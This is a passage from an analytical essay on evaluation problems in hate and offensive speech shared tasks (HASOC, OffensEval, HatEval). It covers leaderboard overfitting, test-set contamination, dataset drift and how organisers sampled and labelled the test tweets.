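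The released labels harmed the published record more than the ranking. *HASOCOne@FIRE-HASOC2020* (Dowlagar and Mamidi, 2021) reports a macro F1 of 0.88 on the 814 English tweets, and *Leveraging Multilingual Transformers for Hate Speech Detection* (Ghosh Roy, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.90. Dowlagar and Mamidi's team officially scored 0.50. Leaderboard tuning cannot explain so large a drop, since teams with a single entry also scored near 0.50. A reader who takes 0.90 as a HASOC 2020 result will be comparing it with official scores from a different set of tweets.

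### One test set for feedback and ranking

In 2021 HASOC used the same tweets for feedback and for the final ranking. Bestgen (2022), a participant, reports in *A simple language-agnostic yet very strong baseline system for hate speech* that each team could submit five runs per competition over 11 days, and that the leaderboard displayed the team's best score. According to Mandl and colleagues, the 65 teams submitted 652 runs in all.

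Bestgen's own entries show how a team can use such feedback without intending to cheat. He first submitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, in all five competitions. He made small changes to its settings, which helped very slightly in two competitions. Then he tried boosted decision trees, a more complex method. They raised his English binary score from 0.764 to 0.782 and his Marathi score from 0.860 to 0.875, which was enough for fourth place in Marathi. They brought no improvement in the other three competitions, so his logistic regression scores stood.

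The trees may well have been better for English and Marathi. Bestgen had set their parameters by cross-validation on the training data, not by trial and error on the leaderboard. Still, the choice between the two methods depended on the test labels, and the Marathi gain of 1.5 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of a score on 625 tweets. Some of that gain is likely to be luck and would not carry over to new tweets.

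Bestgen thought the rule made the contest fairer because teams could not hide their best score from rivals until the end. The rule does treat teams more equally, but it also makes the published scores too high on average, since each is the best of up to five attempts on the test set.

The usual remedy is to divide the test set into a public part, on which teams see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which the organisers use for the final ranking. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a study of how contestants can exploit reported scores, recommends basing the final evaluation only on items for which no contestant received feedback. *HSD Shared Task in VLSP Campaign 2019* (2020) describes a Vietnamese hate speech detection competition that split its test set this way.

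HASOC had a leaderboard in 2023 for a task in which systems marked the hateful words within a tweet. *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2023* (Masud, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the task ran on Kaggle with 182 public and 424 private test items. The winner scored 0.53 on the public items and 0.58 on the private ones. Between the public and private rankings, the team with the most submissions, 22, dropped one place, and a team with two submissions climbed three places to second. One would expect such changes if teams had tuned their systems to the leaderboard, but this is very weak evidence because second and third place were only 0.005 apart and the other teams in the top six kept their order.

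### The Ladder

A private test set protects the final ranking but not the public scores, which can still mislead teams and spectators for as long as the contest lasts. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep those scores accurate as well. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a run arrives, the program calculates its error rate on the public test items.
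3. If the error rate beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, the leaderboard displays the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise it displays the previous best again.

If a team's displayed error is 20 per cent, a run with 19.5 per cent error leaves it unchanged, and a run with 18.6 per cent changes it to 19. The team cannot tell whether the 19.5 per cent run was slightly better than the previous one or much worse. The random-guessing attack therefore fails, because it depends on learning which answer sheets score just above half and which score just below.

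With a margin of one point, the displayed error can fall at most about 100 times, however many runs the team submits. This limits the number of different histories of feedback that a team could possibly see. Blum and Hardt count those histories and apply a standard bound on sampling error to every system that could appear in any of them. They conclude that, with high probability and a suitable margin:

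error of the displayed best score ≤ C × (log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Here C is a constant, k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. The guarantee holds for any strategy, including a deliberate attack. On an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with √k, so 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. With the Ladder, the error bound depends on k only through its logarithm. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

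The Ladder's guarantee is mathematically impressive but weak for datasets of realistic size. With 4,000 test items, 1,000 submissions and the best choice of margin, the full formula guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 22 percentage points of the true score, with 95 per cent probability. With 160 items, it gives no useful bound. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its error was no larger than you would expect from the luckiest random submission.

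That simulation used a version of the Ladder that needs no preset margin. It displays a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired difference between the new run and the previous best. Blum and Hardt admit that this test is mainly a rule of thumb, because it does not account for the number of comparisons or the team's use of earlier feedback.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the method, so that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when participants open several accounts, the number of test items needed rises in proportion. This would be a practical problem for shared tasks, where registration is free.

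Hiding the scores is simpler and safer than the Ladder for a test phase of two or three weeks. The Ladder better suits a benchmark site that accepts submissions for years and has to show each visitor some result.

### Evidence that the damage is usually small

An attack shows only that overfitting is possible. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test items. The 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The Ladder would have changed only a few places in the top ten.

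In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and final results in the same way for more than 100 Kaggle contests. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although contestants received feedback on the public items throughout.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested the effect of long-term test-set reuse. Researchers had compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for about a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of published classifiers on them.

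When Recht and colleagues tested existing classifiers on new test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers' progress was real. If researchers had been fitting their methods to the old test images, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set went with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

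One likely reason for these reassuring results is that the systems are similar. Blum and Hardt noticed that the best submissions to a photo-quality competition tended to fail on the same items, and strong abuse-detection systems probably do too.

### Why small text datasets may be different

The most obvious reason not to rely on these studies for OffensEval or HASOC is test-set size. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and ImageNet's public one has 50,000. OLID's has 860 tweets, only 27 of which are untargeted insults or profanity. By the random-guessing formula, 100 submissions would raise a guesser's accuracy to 53 per cent on 10,000 two-class items and to 61 per cent on 860.

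Overfitting is also easier when a task has few classes, and most abuse tasks have only two to four. With two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong identifies the right one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random answer is almost always wrong, and knowing that it is wrong still leaves 999 other classes.

Replication is also harder for abuse than for photographs. A photograph of a dog taken in 2009 would still be labelled a dog ten years later, but the topics, slang and targets of abuse change within months, and new annotators may differ on what counts as abuse. If systems scored lower on a new version of OLID, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall came from overfitting. Comparing old and new systems would help, as it did for Recht and colleagues, but most shared-task teams leave behind predictions instead of working software.

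The image classifiers in the replication study were trained mostly on the official training images, whereas current language models are trained on much of the public web, which may include the test set.

### Contamination

OLID's tweets and labels have been available online since 2019, and researchers still use them to test new models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) used 13,240 OffensEval sentences, the same number as in OLID's training set, to test Llama 3 and two other language models without further training. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so its training data may have included OLID's tweets and labels. Systems built in 2019 could legitimately train on the official training tweets, but a language model tested without further training is not supposed to have seen the labels already.

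One way to look for contamination is to ask a model to finish a test item. In *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023), Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu gave models the beginning of an item and asked for the rest, once with the dataset's name and once without. If naming the dataset brings the answer much closer to the original wording, the model has probably seen the dataset. Golchin and Surdeanu found signs that GPT-4 had seen three well-known datasets, including one of news articles.

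There seems to be no widely known test of this kind on OLID, HatEval or HASOC data, so the size of the problem is uncertain for these datasets. A completion test would also give only part of the answer. A model may have seen a tweet in an archive without its label, which gives it little help, or it may have learned something from the labels without being able to recite the tweet.

Evidence from software repair suggests that the effect can be large. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025) gave models descriptions of software faults, without the code, and asked which file contained each fault. The best accuracy was 76 per cent on projects in SWE-bench, a popular software repair benchmark, and 53 per cent on projects outside it. Some of that gap may reflect familiarity with famous projects rather than with the benchmark. Abuse detection could in principle be tested in a similar way, by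 comparing results on old tweets with results on new ones labelled under the same guidelines.

A new shared task may contain old text. HASOC's organisers took their 2020 tweets from a public archive, and POLAR's organisers relabelled posts from existing datasets of toxic or hateful text for several languages, including Burmese, Polish and Chinese. In both cases the official labels were new. The 2023 HASOC task carried a greater risk that teams might look up the answers, because Masud and colleagues reused part of a dataset that they describe as publicly available. There is no sign that any team did so, and the winning score of 0.58 only matched that of the organisers' own earlier system.

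Organisers can reduce the risk by collecting texts after the models' training cutoff and by keeping the test labels private for longer. They can also generate the test items. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) proposes using simulated personas to produce harmful content. New synthetic posts cannot have leaked in advance, but a good score on them is useful only if they resemble what real people write.

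### Selective submission

A developer can also get an inflated score by testing many models and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documented this on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the study and defended testing before release as useful to developers and users.

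Shared tasks limit this practice through their rules on which run counts. POLAR counted each team's last run, which prevents a team from choosing its luckiest result as long as the scores are hidden. HASOC counted each team's best run in 2020 and 2021, which in effect made that choice for the team. However, its 2020 tables list the number of entries per team, so readers can see that the winner in English made one and the tenth-placed team made six.

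## Dataset drift, and why OffensEval scores rose

The best English score for detecting offensive tweets at OffensEval rose from 0.829 in 2019 to 0.920 in 2020. Luck or leaderboard tuning can't explain a gain of nine points. Either systems had improved a great deal in one year, or the new test tweets were easier to classify. The ranking would look the same in both cases, so deciding between them requires examining the data and how unchanged systems score on it.

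Dataset drift is a change between two datasets that share a task name. In the table, x stands for a text and y for its label.

| What changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | P(x), the probability of drawing a given text | Organisers search for political keywords one year and collect random tweets the next |
| The class proportions | P(y), the probability of a given label | A quarter of the test tweets are offensive one year and half the next |
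| The labelling of the same text | P(y\|x), the probability that annotators give text x the label y | Annotators count "damn" as offensive one year but not the next |

P(y) is the sum of P(y|x) × P(x) over all texts, so class proportions cannot change unless the texts or the labelling do. They are still worth checking separately, because macro F1 depends on them even if a system gets no better or worse at recognising either class. A change in labelling is the most harmful, because no system can be right on both datasets if annotators call the same tweet offensive in one and harmless in the other.

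### HatEval's training and test tweets

Drift can also occur within a single edition, between the training and test data. Stappen and colleagues found a severe case in HatEval's English tweets. They counted how often tweets with certain phrases were labelled "hateful". In *Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (2020) did the same for hashtags.

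| Phrase | Hateful in training and development data | Hateful in test data |
|---|---|---|
| "build the wall" or "build that wall" | 97% | 35% |
| "Make America great again" (MAGA) | 88% | 29% |
| "illegal aliens" | 89% | 33% |
| "bitch" | 79% | 46% |
| #buildthatwall | 100% | about 20% |

A system that learned to treat "build the wall" as a sign of hate was almost always right during development and wrong about two times in three on the test set. Stappen and colleagues trained a neural network that did well on the development tweets. On the test set it found 94 per cent of the hateful tweets, but only 43 per cent of the tweets it flagged were hateful. It wrongly flagged 1,564 of the 2,971 test tweets, and 80 per cent of those contained at least one of the phrases the team had singled out. These figures imply that the network flagged about 92 per cent of the test set. Flagging every tweet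 would have been right 42 per cent of the time, so the network had learned almost nothing that helped on the test tweets.

Other teams had the same trouble. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019) reports an F1 of about 81 per cent on the training data and 36 per cent on the official test. Memorising the training data may explain some of that drop, but Basile and colleagues also found that the three best systems all mislabelled the same 569 test tweets, and that 89 per cent of these errors were false alarms. In one of the tweets, the writer fondly describes a video call in which their mother jokingly called herself a "bitch".

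The class proportions did not reveal the problem. Only about 10 per cent of all the tweets the organisers had annotated were hateful, so they selected tweets to bring that share to about 42 per cent in both the training and the test data.

The baselines suggest that the English data, not weak teams, caused the low scores. Basile and colleagues' support vector machine, with default settings, scored 0.451 in English, and 49 per cent of the 69 submissions beat it. In Spanish the same method scored 0.701, and 51 per cent of the submissions beat it. The baseline ranked near the middle in both languages, but the middle score was about 0.25 lower in English.

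In a second English sub-task, systems had to decide whether a tweet was hateful, whether its target was an individual, and whether its author was aggressive. Basile and colleagues ranked the systems by the share of tweets with all three answers right. A program that called every tweet "not hateful" got 58.0 per cent, while the best of the 39 submissions got 57.0 per cent. The program produced no false alarms, which was a large advantage on these tweets.

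### Reshuffling HatEval

Atapattu and colleagues merged all of HatEval's English tweets, shuffled them and divided them again in the original proportions. In each new part, roughly 60 per cent of the tweets with #buildthatwall were hateful. Their system, a vote among three classifiers built on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), scored 0.49 on the official test set and 0.73 when retrained and tested on the reshuffled data.

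They also rebuilt the method of the official winner, Fermi, which had scored 0.65. On the reshuffled data it did about as well as the DistilBERT system, although the gap between them had been 16 points. The drift had therefore affected the systems' ranking as well as their scores. Fermi's method may have won because it relied less on the misleading phrases, rather than because it was generally better at detecting hate.

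Stappen and colleagues redivided the data so that each part had the same mixture of labels and key phrases. On the new split, their best model scored 0.69, up from 0.61, and a support vector machine scored 0.65, up from 0.60. A few models did not improve. These scores appear to be F1 for the hateful class alone. Flagging every tweet as hateful would score 0.59 on that measure, so the models' original scores were close to what they would have got by doing that.

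The gains after reshuffling may exaggerate how well the systems had learned to detect hate. HatEval's organisers collected some of the tweets by downloading the histories of people they had identified as haters. A random division can put one person's tweets in both the training and the test data, and a system may then score higher by recognising that person's style. One argument for keeping the original division is that a filter in daily use will encounter familiar phrases in new contexts, and HatEval's low scores may be a better warning of this than the scores after reshuffling. But the organisers had not set out to test systems for such a change, and teams could not have prepared for it.

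### Phrases in new contexts

HatEval's figures look like a change in labelling, but annotators can apply the same standard throughout and still produce them. The share of hateful tweets among those with a given phrase depends on the contexts in which people use the phrase:

P(hateful | phrase) = Σ P(hateful | phrase, context) × P(context | phrase)

Suppose that some tweets containing "build the wall" demand the wall and the rest report or mock the demand. Annotators label 98 per cent of the demands hateful and 5 per cent of the other tweets. If demands make up 99 per cent of the tweets with the phrase, annotators will label 97 per cent of all those tweets hateful. If demands make up 32 per cent, they will label 35 per cent hateful, without having changed how they judge any tweet.

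Stappen and colleagues suspect that the organisers collected the test tweets separately, from another period or on other themes. They contrast a training tweet that calls for feminists to be burned with a test tweet that uses "bitch" while cheering women on. Basile and colleagues partly confirm this, reporting that most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection made for two contests on misogyny. That could explain the shift for "bitch" but not for "build the wall", because they date most of the tweets about immigrants to between July and September 2018.

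P(y|x) had changed for a system that relied on single phrases, because it used no other part of x, but perhaps only P(x) had changed for a reader who considered the whole tweet. One way to check would be to have new annotators label a mix of training and test tweets, and see whether their labels differ from the originals in the same way in both sets.

### How the organisers built SOLID

In OffensEval's case, the organisers credited the higher scores to new training data. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *SOLID*, describe how they made the dataset:

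1. They collected over 12 million tweets in 2019 by searching for the 20 most common English words, such as "the" and "of". OLID's tweets had come from searches for keywords that often accompany offence.
2. They trained four models on OLID. Two relied mainly on words and short word sequences (PMI and FastText), one was a recurrent neural network, and one was BERT.
3. Each model estimated how likely each tweet was to be offensive. The organisers published the average of the four estimates and their standard deviation, so that teams could leave out tweets on which the models disagreed.
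4. They repeated the process for the type of offence and its target, using only tweets that the models considered offensive.

The method, democratic co-training, assumes that different kinds of model make different mistakes, so their average is more reliable than a single model. The training set had 9,089,140 tweets, about 16 per cent of them in the offensive class. That share is surprisingly large, since Rosenthal and colleagues put the rate among random tweets at under 3 per cent. Either the models wrongly labelled many tweets as offensive or the lower figure is based on a narrower definition of offence.

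### The argument that SOLID raised the scores

Zampieri and colleagues noted in 2020 that the best scores in sub-tasks A and C were much higher than the year before. They took this as a sign that SOLID had helped the models, and that machine labelling was a workable alternative to labelling by hand. They also promised a more detailed analysis. The argument needs four premises:

1. The best scores rose.
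2. The test tweets of 2020 were as hard to classify as those of 2019.
3. The best systems learned from SOLID's labels.
4. Nothing else raised the scores, such as better pretrained models.

Scores rose in sub-task A and in sub-task C, where they went from 0.660 to 0.715. In sub-task B the best score fell slightly, from 0.755 to 0.746.

The overview gives two scores for the winner of sub-task A, 0.9204 and 0.9223. Wiedemann, Yimam and Biemann (2020), in *UHH-LT at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, report 0.9204 for the winning entry, a majority vote among ten versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The higher score came from a group of ALBERT models, another BERT successor, that the team tested after the competition.

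The same system description contradicts the third premise. UHH-LT trained its classifier only on OLID's labels, reasoning that SOLID's labels could not contain more useful information because the models that produced them had been trained on OLID. That is too strong as a general rule, because averaging several models over millions of new texts can remove some of their errors, but UHH-LT won without SOLID's labels. The team did use the text of 436,123 SOLID tweets to continue RoBERTa's pretraining, teaching the model to fill in missing words in tweets before training it to recognise offence.

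UHH-LT's experiments also show how much the other changes contributed. The table starts with NULI, the winner of 2019.

| System | Test tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NULI: BERT-base trained on OLID | 2019 | 0.829 |
| UHH-LT: BERT-base trained on OLID | 2020 | 0.910 |
| UHH-LT: RoBERTa-large trained on OLID, average of ten runs | 2020 | 0.919 |
| UHH-LT: the same with further pretraining on SOLID tweets, average of ten runs | 2020 | 0.921 |
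| UHH-LT: winning entry, a vote among ten versions | 2020 | 0.920 |

The first two rows use the same pretrained model and training labels, but they differ by about eight of the nine points. The newer pretrained model added about one point, so the fourth premise is not quite true either. Further pretraining on SOLID's tweets added 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error.

The first two rows come from different teams with different training settings. NULI's score was also the highest of 104, so luck probably raised it a little. A fairer comparison would use one team's model on both test sets.

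### One model on both test sets

Rosenthal and colleagues made that comparison by training BERT once on OLID alone and once on OLID plus SOLID, then testing both versions on the old and the new tweets.

| Training data for BERT | OLID test set (860 tweets) | SOLID test set (5,993 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| OLID alone | 0.816 | 0.922 |
| OLID and SOLID | 0.809 | 0.923 |

The rise from the top left of the table to the bottom right can be divided into two parts:

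total rise = (old training, new test − old training, old test) + (new training, new test − old training, new test)

0.107 = 0.106 + 0.001

The change of test set accounts for 10.6 points and the extra training data for 0.1. On the old test set, SOLID lowered the score by 0.7 points, well within the sampling error for 860 tweets. BERT was trained on only 20,000 of the SOLID tweets in this experiment, but Rosenthal and colleagues found that using more did not help.

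The difference between the test sets is even clearer with FastText, a much simpler classifier. Trained on OLID alone, it scored 0.662 on the 2019 test set and 0.856 on the 2020 test set, higher than NULI's winning score of 0.829 in 2019. In the 2020 competition, 75 of the 81 ranked systems also scored above 0.829.

SOLID's labels helped FastText, a weak model, raising its score on the old test set by nearly six points to 0.720. They did not help BERT, which had already learned most of what it could about this sub-task from OLID. The organisers' explanation for the higher scores in sub-task A is therefore almost entirely wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues, who include several of the organisers, attribute the high scores partly to the number of easy tweets in the new test set.

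### Why the new tweets were easier

Offensive tweets made up 28 per cent of the test set in both years, but the organisers chose the tweets differently.

They first ran the four OLID-trained models on tweets held out from the training data. They sorted the tweets into "easy" and "hard" according to the models' confidence, but any tweet could enter the test set only if BERT, FastText and PMI agreed on its label. This probably excluded a large share of the tweets, since in a separate count the four models agreed on only 52 per cent.

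For the offensive class, people then checked the models' choices. For the other class, the organisers added 2,500 unchecked tweets that the models had rated as not offensive with high confidence. These made up 64 per cent of the 3,897 tweets in the competition's test set. Most of the labels are probably correct, because models are seldom wrong when they rate a tweet as harmless with high confidence. But a team that trained BERT on OLID was tested largely on tweets that were easy for another BERT trained on OLID.

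People had labelled only 307 of the 2,807 tweets in the test set's "not offensive" class, and the other 2,500 had unchecked machine labels. UHH-LT's RoBERTa models with further pretraining recognised 91.5 per cent of the class on average, which leaves about 238 false alarms. If the models agreed with the machine labels on all 2,500 unchecked tweets, every false alarm fell among the 307, and the models got only 69 of those right. Macro F1 on the hand-labelled tweets alone would then be about 0.62 instead of 0.92. The lower figure understates the models' general quality, because most of the 307 tweets reached the annotators only after earlier models had mistaken them for offensive. The higher figure overstates it, because the 2,500 unchecked tweets were ones that earlier models had already classed as not offensive.

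Rosenthal and colleagues also scored the easy and hard tweets in their larger test set separately. BERT trained on both datasets scored 0.983 on the easy tweets and 0.570 on the hard ones, which made up about a fifth of the total. A list of 22 offensive words scored 0.936 and 0.580, so BERT was no better than the list on the hard tweets. One hard tweet calls a whole country "morons", and another compares a woman's dancing to a stripper's.

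The labelling may also have changed slightly. Crowdworkers labelled OLID, whereas five of the organisers labelled the new tweets. The organisers report agreement of 0.988 on whether a tweet is offensive, but they measured it on only 48 tweets, all of which the models had already rated offensive. Only one person labelled each of the remaining tweets. Wiedemann and colleagues list a tweet consisting of a user name and "What the fuck" among their false positives, although OLID's definition counts any profanity as offensive. Such cases would lower scores in 2020, so they cannot explain the rise.

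### Sub-task B, where drift hid an improvement

In sub-task B, which separates targeted from untargeted offence, the majority class changed between the 2019 and 2020 test sets. The 2019 set had 213 targeted tweets and 27 untargeted ones, while the 2020 set had 850 targeted and 1,072 untargeted. Untargeted tweets were still a minority in the training data, at 12 per cent of OLID's offensive tweets and 21 per cent of SOLID's.

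The winner of 2019, jhan014, shows what this does to macro F1. Its system recognised 211 of the targeted tweets and 11 of the untargeted ones. If it had recognised the same share of each class in 2020, it would have labelled about 842 of the 850 targeted tweets correctly and 437 of the 1,072 untargeted ones:

F1 for "targeted" = 2 × 842 / (2 × 842 + 8 + 635) ≈ 0.72

F1 for "untargeted" = 2 × 437 / (2 × 437 + 8 + 635) ≈ 0.58

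Its macro F1 would have fallen to 0.65, although the system recognised each class exactly as well as before. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 27 untargeted tweets, and the result could lie between about 0.54 and 0.76.

The experiments with BERT are better evidence:

| Sub-task and training data | OLID test set | SOLID test set |
|---|---|---|
| B, OLID alone | 0.687 | 0.559 |
| B, OLID and SOLID | 0.729 | 0.666 |
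| C, OLID alone | 0.589 | 0.627 |
| C, OLID and SOLID | 0.643 | 0.645 |

In sub-task B, the unchanged model scored 12.8 points lower on the new test set. Adding SOLID to the training data recovered 10.7 of those points. The best competition score of 2020, 0.746, was slightly below that of 2019, but it probably came from a better system on a harder test. Drift had the opposite effect in sub-task A, where it produced an apparent improvement.

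The organisers have a stronger case in sub-task C, identifying the target of the offence. SOLID raised BERT's score by 5.4 points on the old test set and by 1.8 on the new one. BERT trained on OLID alone scored 3.8 points higher on the new tweets than on the old ones. The share of the total rise due to the training data therefore depends on which test set is used to measure it. UHH-LT scored 0.668 in this sub-task without SOLID's labels, above the best score of 2019.

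### Making editions comparable

The comparison with BERT works because the same model was tested on both sets of tweets. Organisers can plan for such an overlap by also scoring every new system on some of the old test items. SemEval's task on sentiment in tweets did this in its second year. Rosenthal, Nakov and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 9*, tested systems on new sets of ordinary tweets, sarcastic tweets and sentences from LiveJournal blogs, as well as on tweets and text messages from 2013. The 2013 items and their labels had stayed the same, so any change in the best score on them had to come from the systems. In a later account of both editions, Nakov and his fellow organisers report that results improved between the two years.

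Rosenthal, Mohammad and colleagues (2015) reran two of the task's sub-tasks from earlier years and ranked teams separately on the new test set and on a "progress test set". Li, Xu and colleagues (2015) came seventh of 40 on the new tweets and fourth on the progress set in judging the sentiment of whole tweets. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2016) describes the fourth edition, which again included two reruns. Sara Rosenthal and Preslav Nakov later helped to organise OffensEval, whose 2020 English test set shared no tweets with the 2019 set.

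Teams can train on common items once organisers publish the labels, as UHH-LT legitimately did with OLID's test set in 2020. Organisers would have to forbid this or keep some of the labels secret from the start. They also need new items because old ones become dated. Higher scores on tweets from 2013 show only that systems have improved on the language of 2013.

Rerunning old systems on the new data requires no secret labels. For OffensEval, the obvious candidate was the convolutional neural network that served as a baseline in 2019 and scored 0.800. The only baseline in the 2020 English rankings was a program that always gave the most common label. If the organisers had also run the old network and it had scored close to 0.9, readers would have known that the test had become easier.

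Running new systems on old data is the easiest option for later researchers. In *OffensEval 2023*, Zampieri, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) tested six large language models on the 2019 and 2020 test sets without training them for the task. Most did worse than the best systems from the competitions, though Flan-T5 was competitive. Drift cannot distort this comparison, because the old and new systems classified the same tweets. However, OLID had been online for four years, so contamination could distort it if the models had seen the test data in training.

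Keeping part of the first test set unpublished would guard against both problems. Checking a rise of nine points would take a few hundred tweets, but confirming a gain of one or two points would take several thousand.

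## Why HASOC scores cannot be lined up from year to year

The best English score for telling harmful posts from harmless ones at HASOC was 0.79 in 2019, 0.52 in 2020 and 0.83 in 2021. Systems are unlikely to have lost nearly all their ability in one year and regained it in the next. OffensEval's jump has a clear explanation because researchers tested one model on both years' tweets. HASOC has no such test, so the evidence has to come from how the organisers built each dataset and what the teams reported.

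The table covers the three editions with the same binary task, which was to separate hateful, offensive or profane posts (HOF) from the rest (NOT). The 2019 scores and class shares come from that edition's overview, by Modha, Mandl and colleagues. Post counts include training, development and test data.

| Edition and language | Source | Search method | Posts | HOF in test set | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
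| 2019 English | Twitter, Facebook | Keywords and hashtags | 7,005 | 25% | 0.79 |
| 2019 Hindi | Twitter, Facebook | Keywords and hashtags | 5,983 | 46% | 0.81 |
| 2019 German | Twitter, Facebook | Keywords and hashtags | 4,669 | 16% | 0.62 |
| 2020 English | Twitter archive | Weak classifier | 5,335 | 51% | 0.52 |
| 2020 Hindi | Twitter archive | Weak classifier | 4,288 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 2020 German | Twitter archive | Weak classifier | 3,425 | 25% | 0.52 |
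| 2021 English | Twitter | Hashtags, weak classifier, profane keywords | 5,124 | 62% | 0.83 |
| 2021 Hindi | Twitter | Hashtags, weak classifier, profane keywords | 6,126 | 33% | 0.78 |
| 2021 Marathi | Twitter | Curse words and topic phrases | 2,499 | 33% | 0.91 |

### From keywords to a weak classifier

In 2019 the organisers searched for posts using keywords and hashtags that often appear in hostile ones. A year later Mandl and colleagues criticised this practice, including their own use of it, because a hand-made list covers only the topics and words its makers think of. Sampling tweets at random would avoid the problem, but so few tweets are hateful that annotators would have to read a very large number to find enough examples.

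HASOC's *Hate Speech and Offensive Content Identification in Indo-European Languages* (2020), the call for the second edition, announced a new method that worked "independently of a seed word set". It had five steps:

1. The organisers downloaded a public archive of tweets from May 2019. They used the whole month for German and three days for English and Hindi.
2. They sorted the tweets by language. An average day had about 1.3 million English tweets, 24,000 Hindi ones and 12,500 German ones. From the English tweets they drew 35,000 candidates.
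3. They trained a support vector machine on older datasets, using only the words in each tweet. For English these were OLID and HASOC 2019. For Hindi and German, the organisers combined HASOC 2019 with data from two other competitions, TRAC and GermEval 2018. They wanted a weak classifier, with an F1 of about 0.5.
4. They kept the tweets that the classifier flagged, which came to about 2,600 of the 35,000 English candidates, and added a random 5 per cent of those it had not flagged.
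5. Two annotators labelled each tweet without knowing what the classifier had predicted.

For German the classifier flagged only about 150 tweets a day, which is why the organisers needed the whole month.

In 2021 Mandl and colleagues went back to selecting tweets by topic. They collected tweets during India's second wave of COVID-19 and after post-election violence in West Bengal, following trending hashtags such as #ResignModi, #chinesevirus and #BengalBurning. They then trained another weak classifier on the HASOC data of 2019 and 2020, drew tweets at random from those it flagged, and again added 5 per cent of those it did not flag. They also searched for profane keywords to get more tweets of the harmful class (HOF). They wanted a balanced dataset, but 65 per cent of the English training tweets were HOF, against 31 per cent of the Hindi ones.

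The organisers took the Marathi tweets from a separate, existing dataset called MOLD, which was built by searching for 22 common Marathi curse words and for phrases about politics, entertainment and sport.

### How old datasets shape new ones

A classifier trained on old data works like a very long keyword list. It has learned which words went with harmful labels in earlier editions, and it looks for those words in the new tweets. If s is the chance that it flags a given kind of tweet, the chance that the tweet reaches the annotators is:

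P(selected) = s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

Suppose that half of hateful tweets contain slurs that also appear in the old datasets, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of them. The other half express contempt in ordinary words, and the classifier flags 5 per cent of those. The organisers would then select 81 per cent of the tweets with familiar slurs and just under 10 per cent of the others, so nearly nine in ten hateful tweets in the new dataset would contain a familiar slur. A classifier trained on that dataset would have even fewer examples of contempt in ordinary words to learn from, and the next edition's dataset would be skewed further towards familiar slurs.

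HASOC's English data depended indirectly on keywords even in 2020, when the organisers wrote no new seed list. The 2020 classifier was trained on OLID and HASOC's 2019 data, both of which consisted of tweets found with keywords. Its output then helped to train the 2021 classifier.

The make-up of the harmful class also changed a great deal from one edition to the next.

| English training data | Hate speech | Offence | Profanity |
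|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 51% | 20% | 30% |
| 2020 | 9% | 17% | 74% |
| 2021 | 27% | 25% | 48% |

Mandl and colleagues attribute the large amount of profanity in the 2020 data to the new sampling method. The classifier is probably only part of the cause, since people swear on Twitter far more often than they attack groups, and any sample closer to the ordinary stream of tweets will contain more swearing. The labels on the unflagged tweets could separate the two causes, because many hateful tweets among them would mean that the classifier was missing hate. The organisers had those labels but did not publish how many of the unflagged tweets were hateful.

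A system that does well on the 2020 English data is therefore mostly good at recognising swear words, which makes that year's official scores even stranger.

### Scores at the level of chance

Almost no system in the 2020 rankings did better than guessing. The level of guessing is easy to work out. Suppose that a system's answers have nothing to do with the gold labels, and that a class makes up a share p of the labels and a share q of the answers. Its expected F1 is then roughly:

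expected F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

If the system guesses each class as often as it occurs, q equals p and the formula reduces to p. The class shares add up to 1, so the macro average over K classes is 1/K, however uneven the classes are. Any other mix of guesses gives a lower average. Guessing therefore scores at most about 0.50 with two classes and 0.25 with four.

On HASOC's results page, the median team in the binary sub-task scored 0.498 in English, 0.506 in Hindi and 0.503 in German. In the finer sub-task, which had four classes (hate speech, offence, profanity and none of these), the medians were 0.239, 0.240 and 0.258. The medians in each sub-task were similar across the three languages, even though the share of harmful tweets ranged from 25 to 51 per cent.

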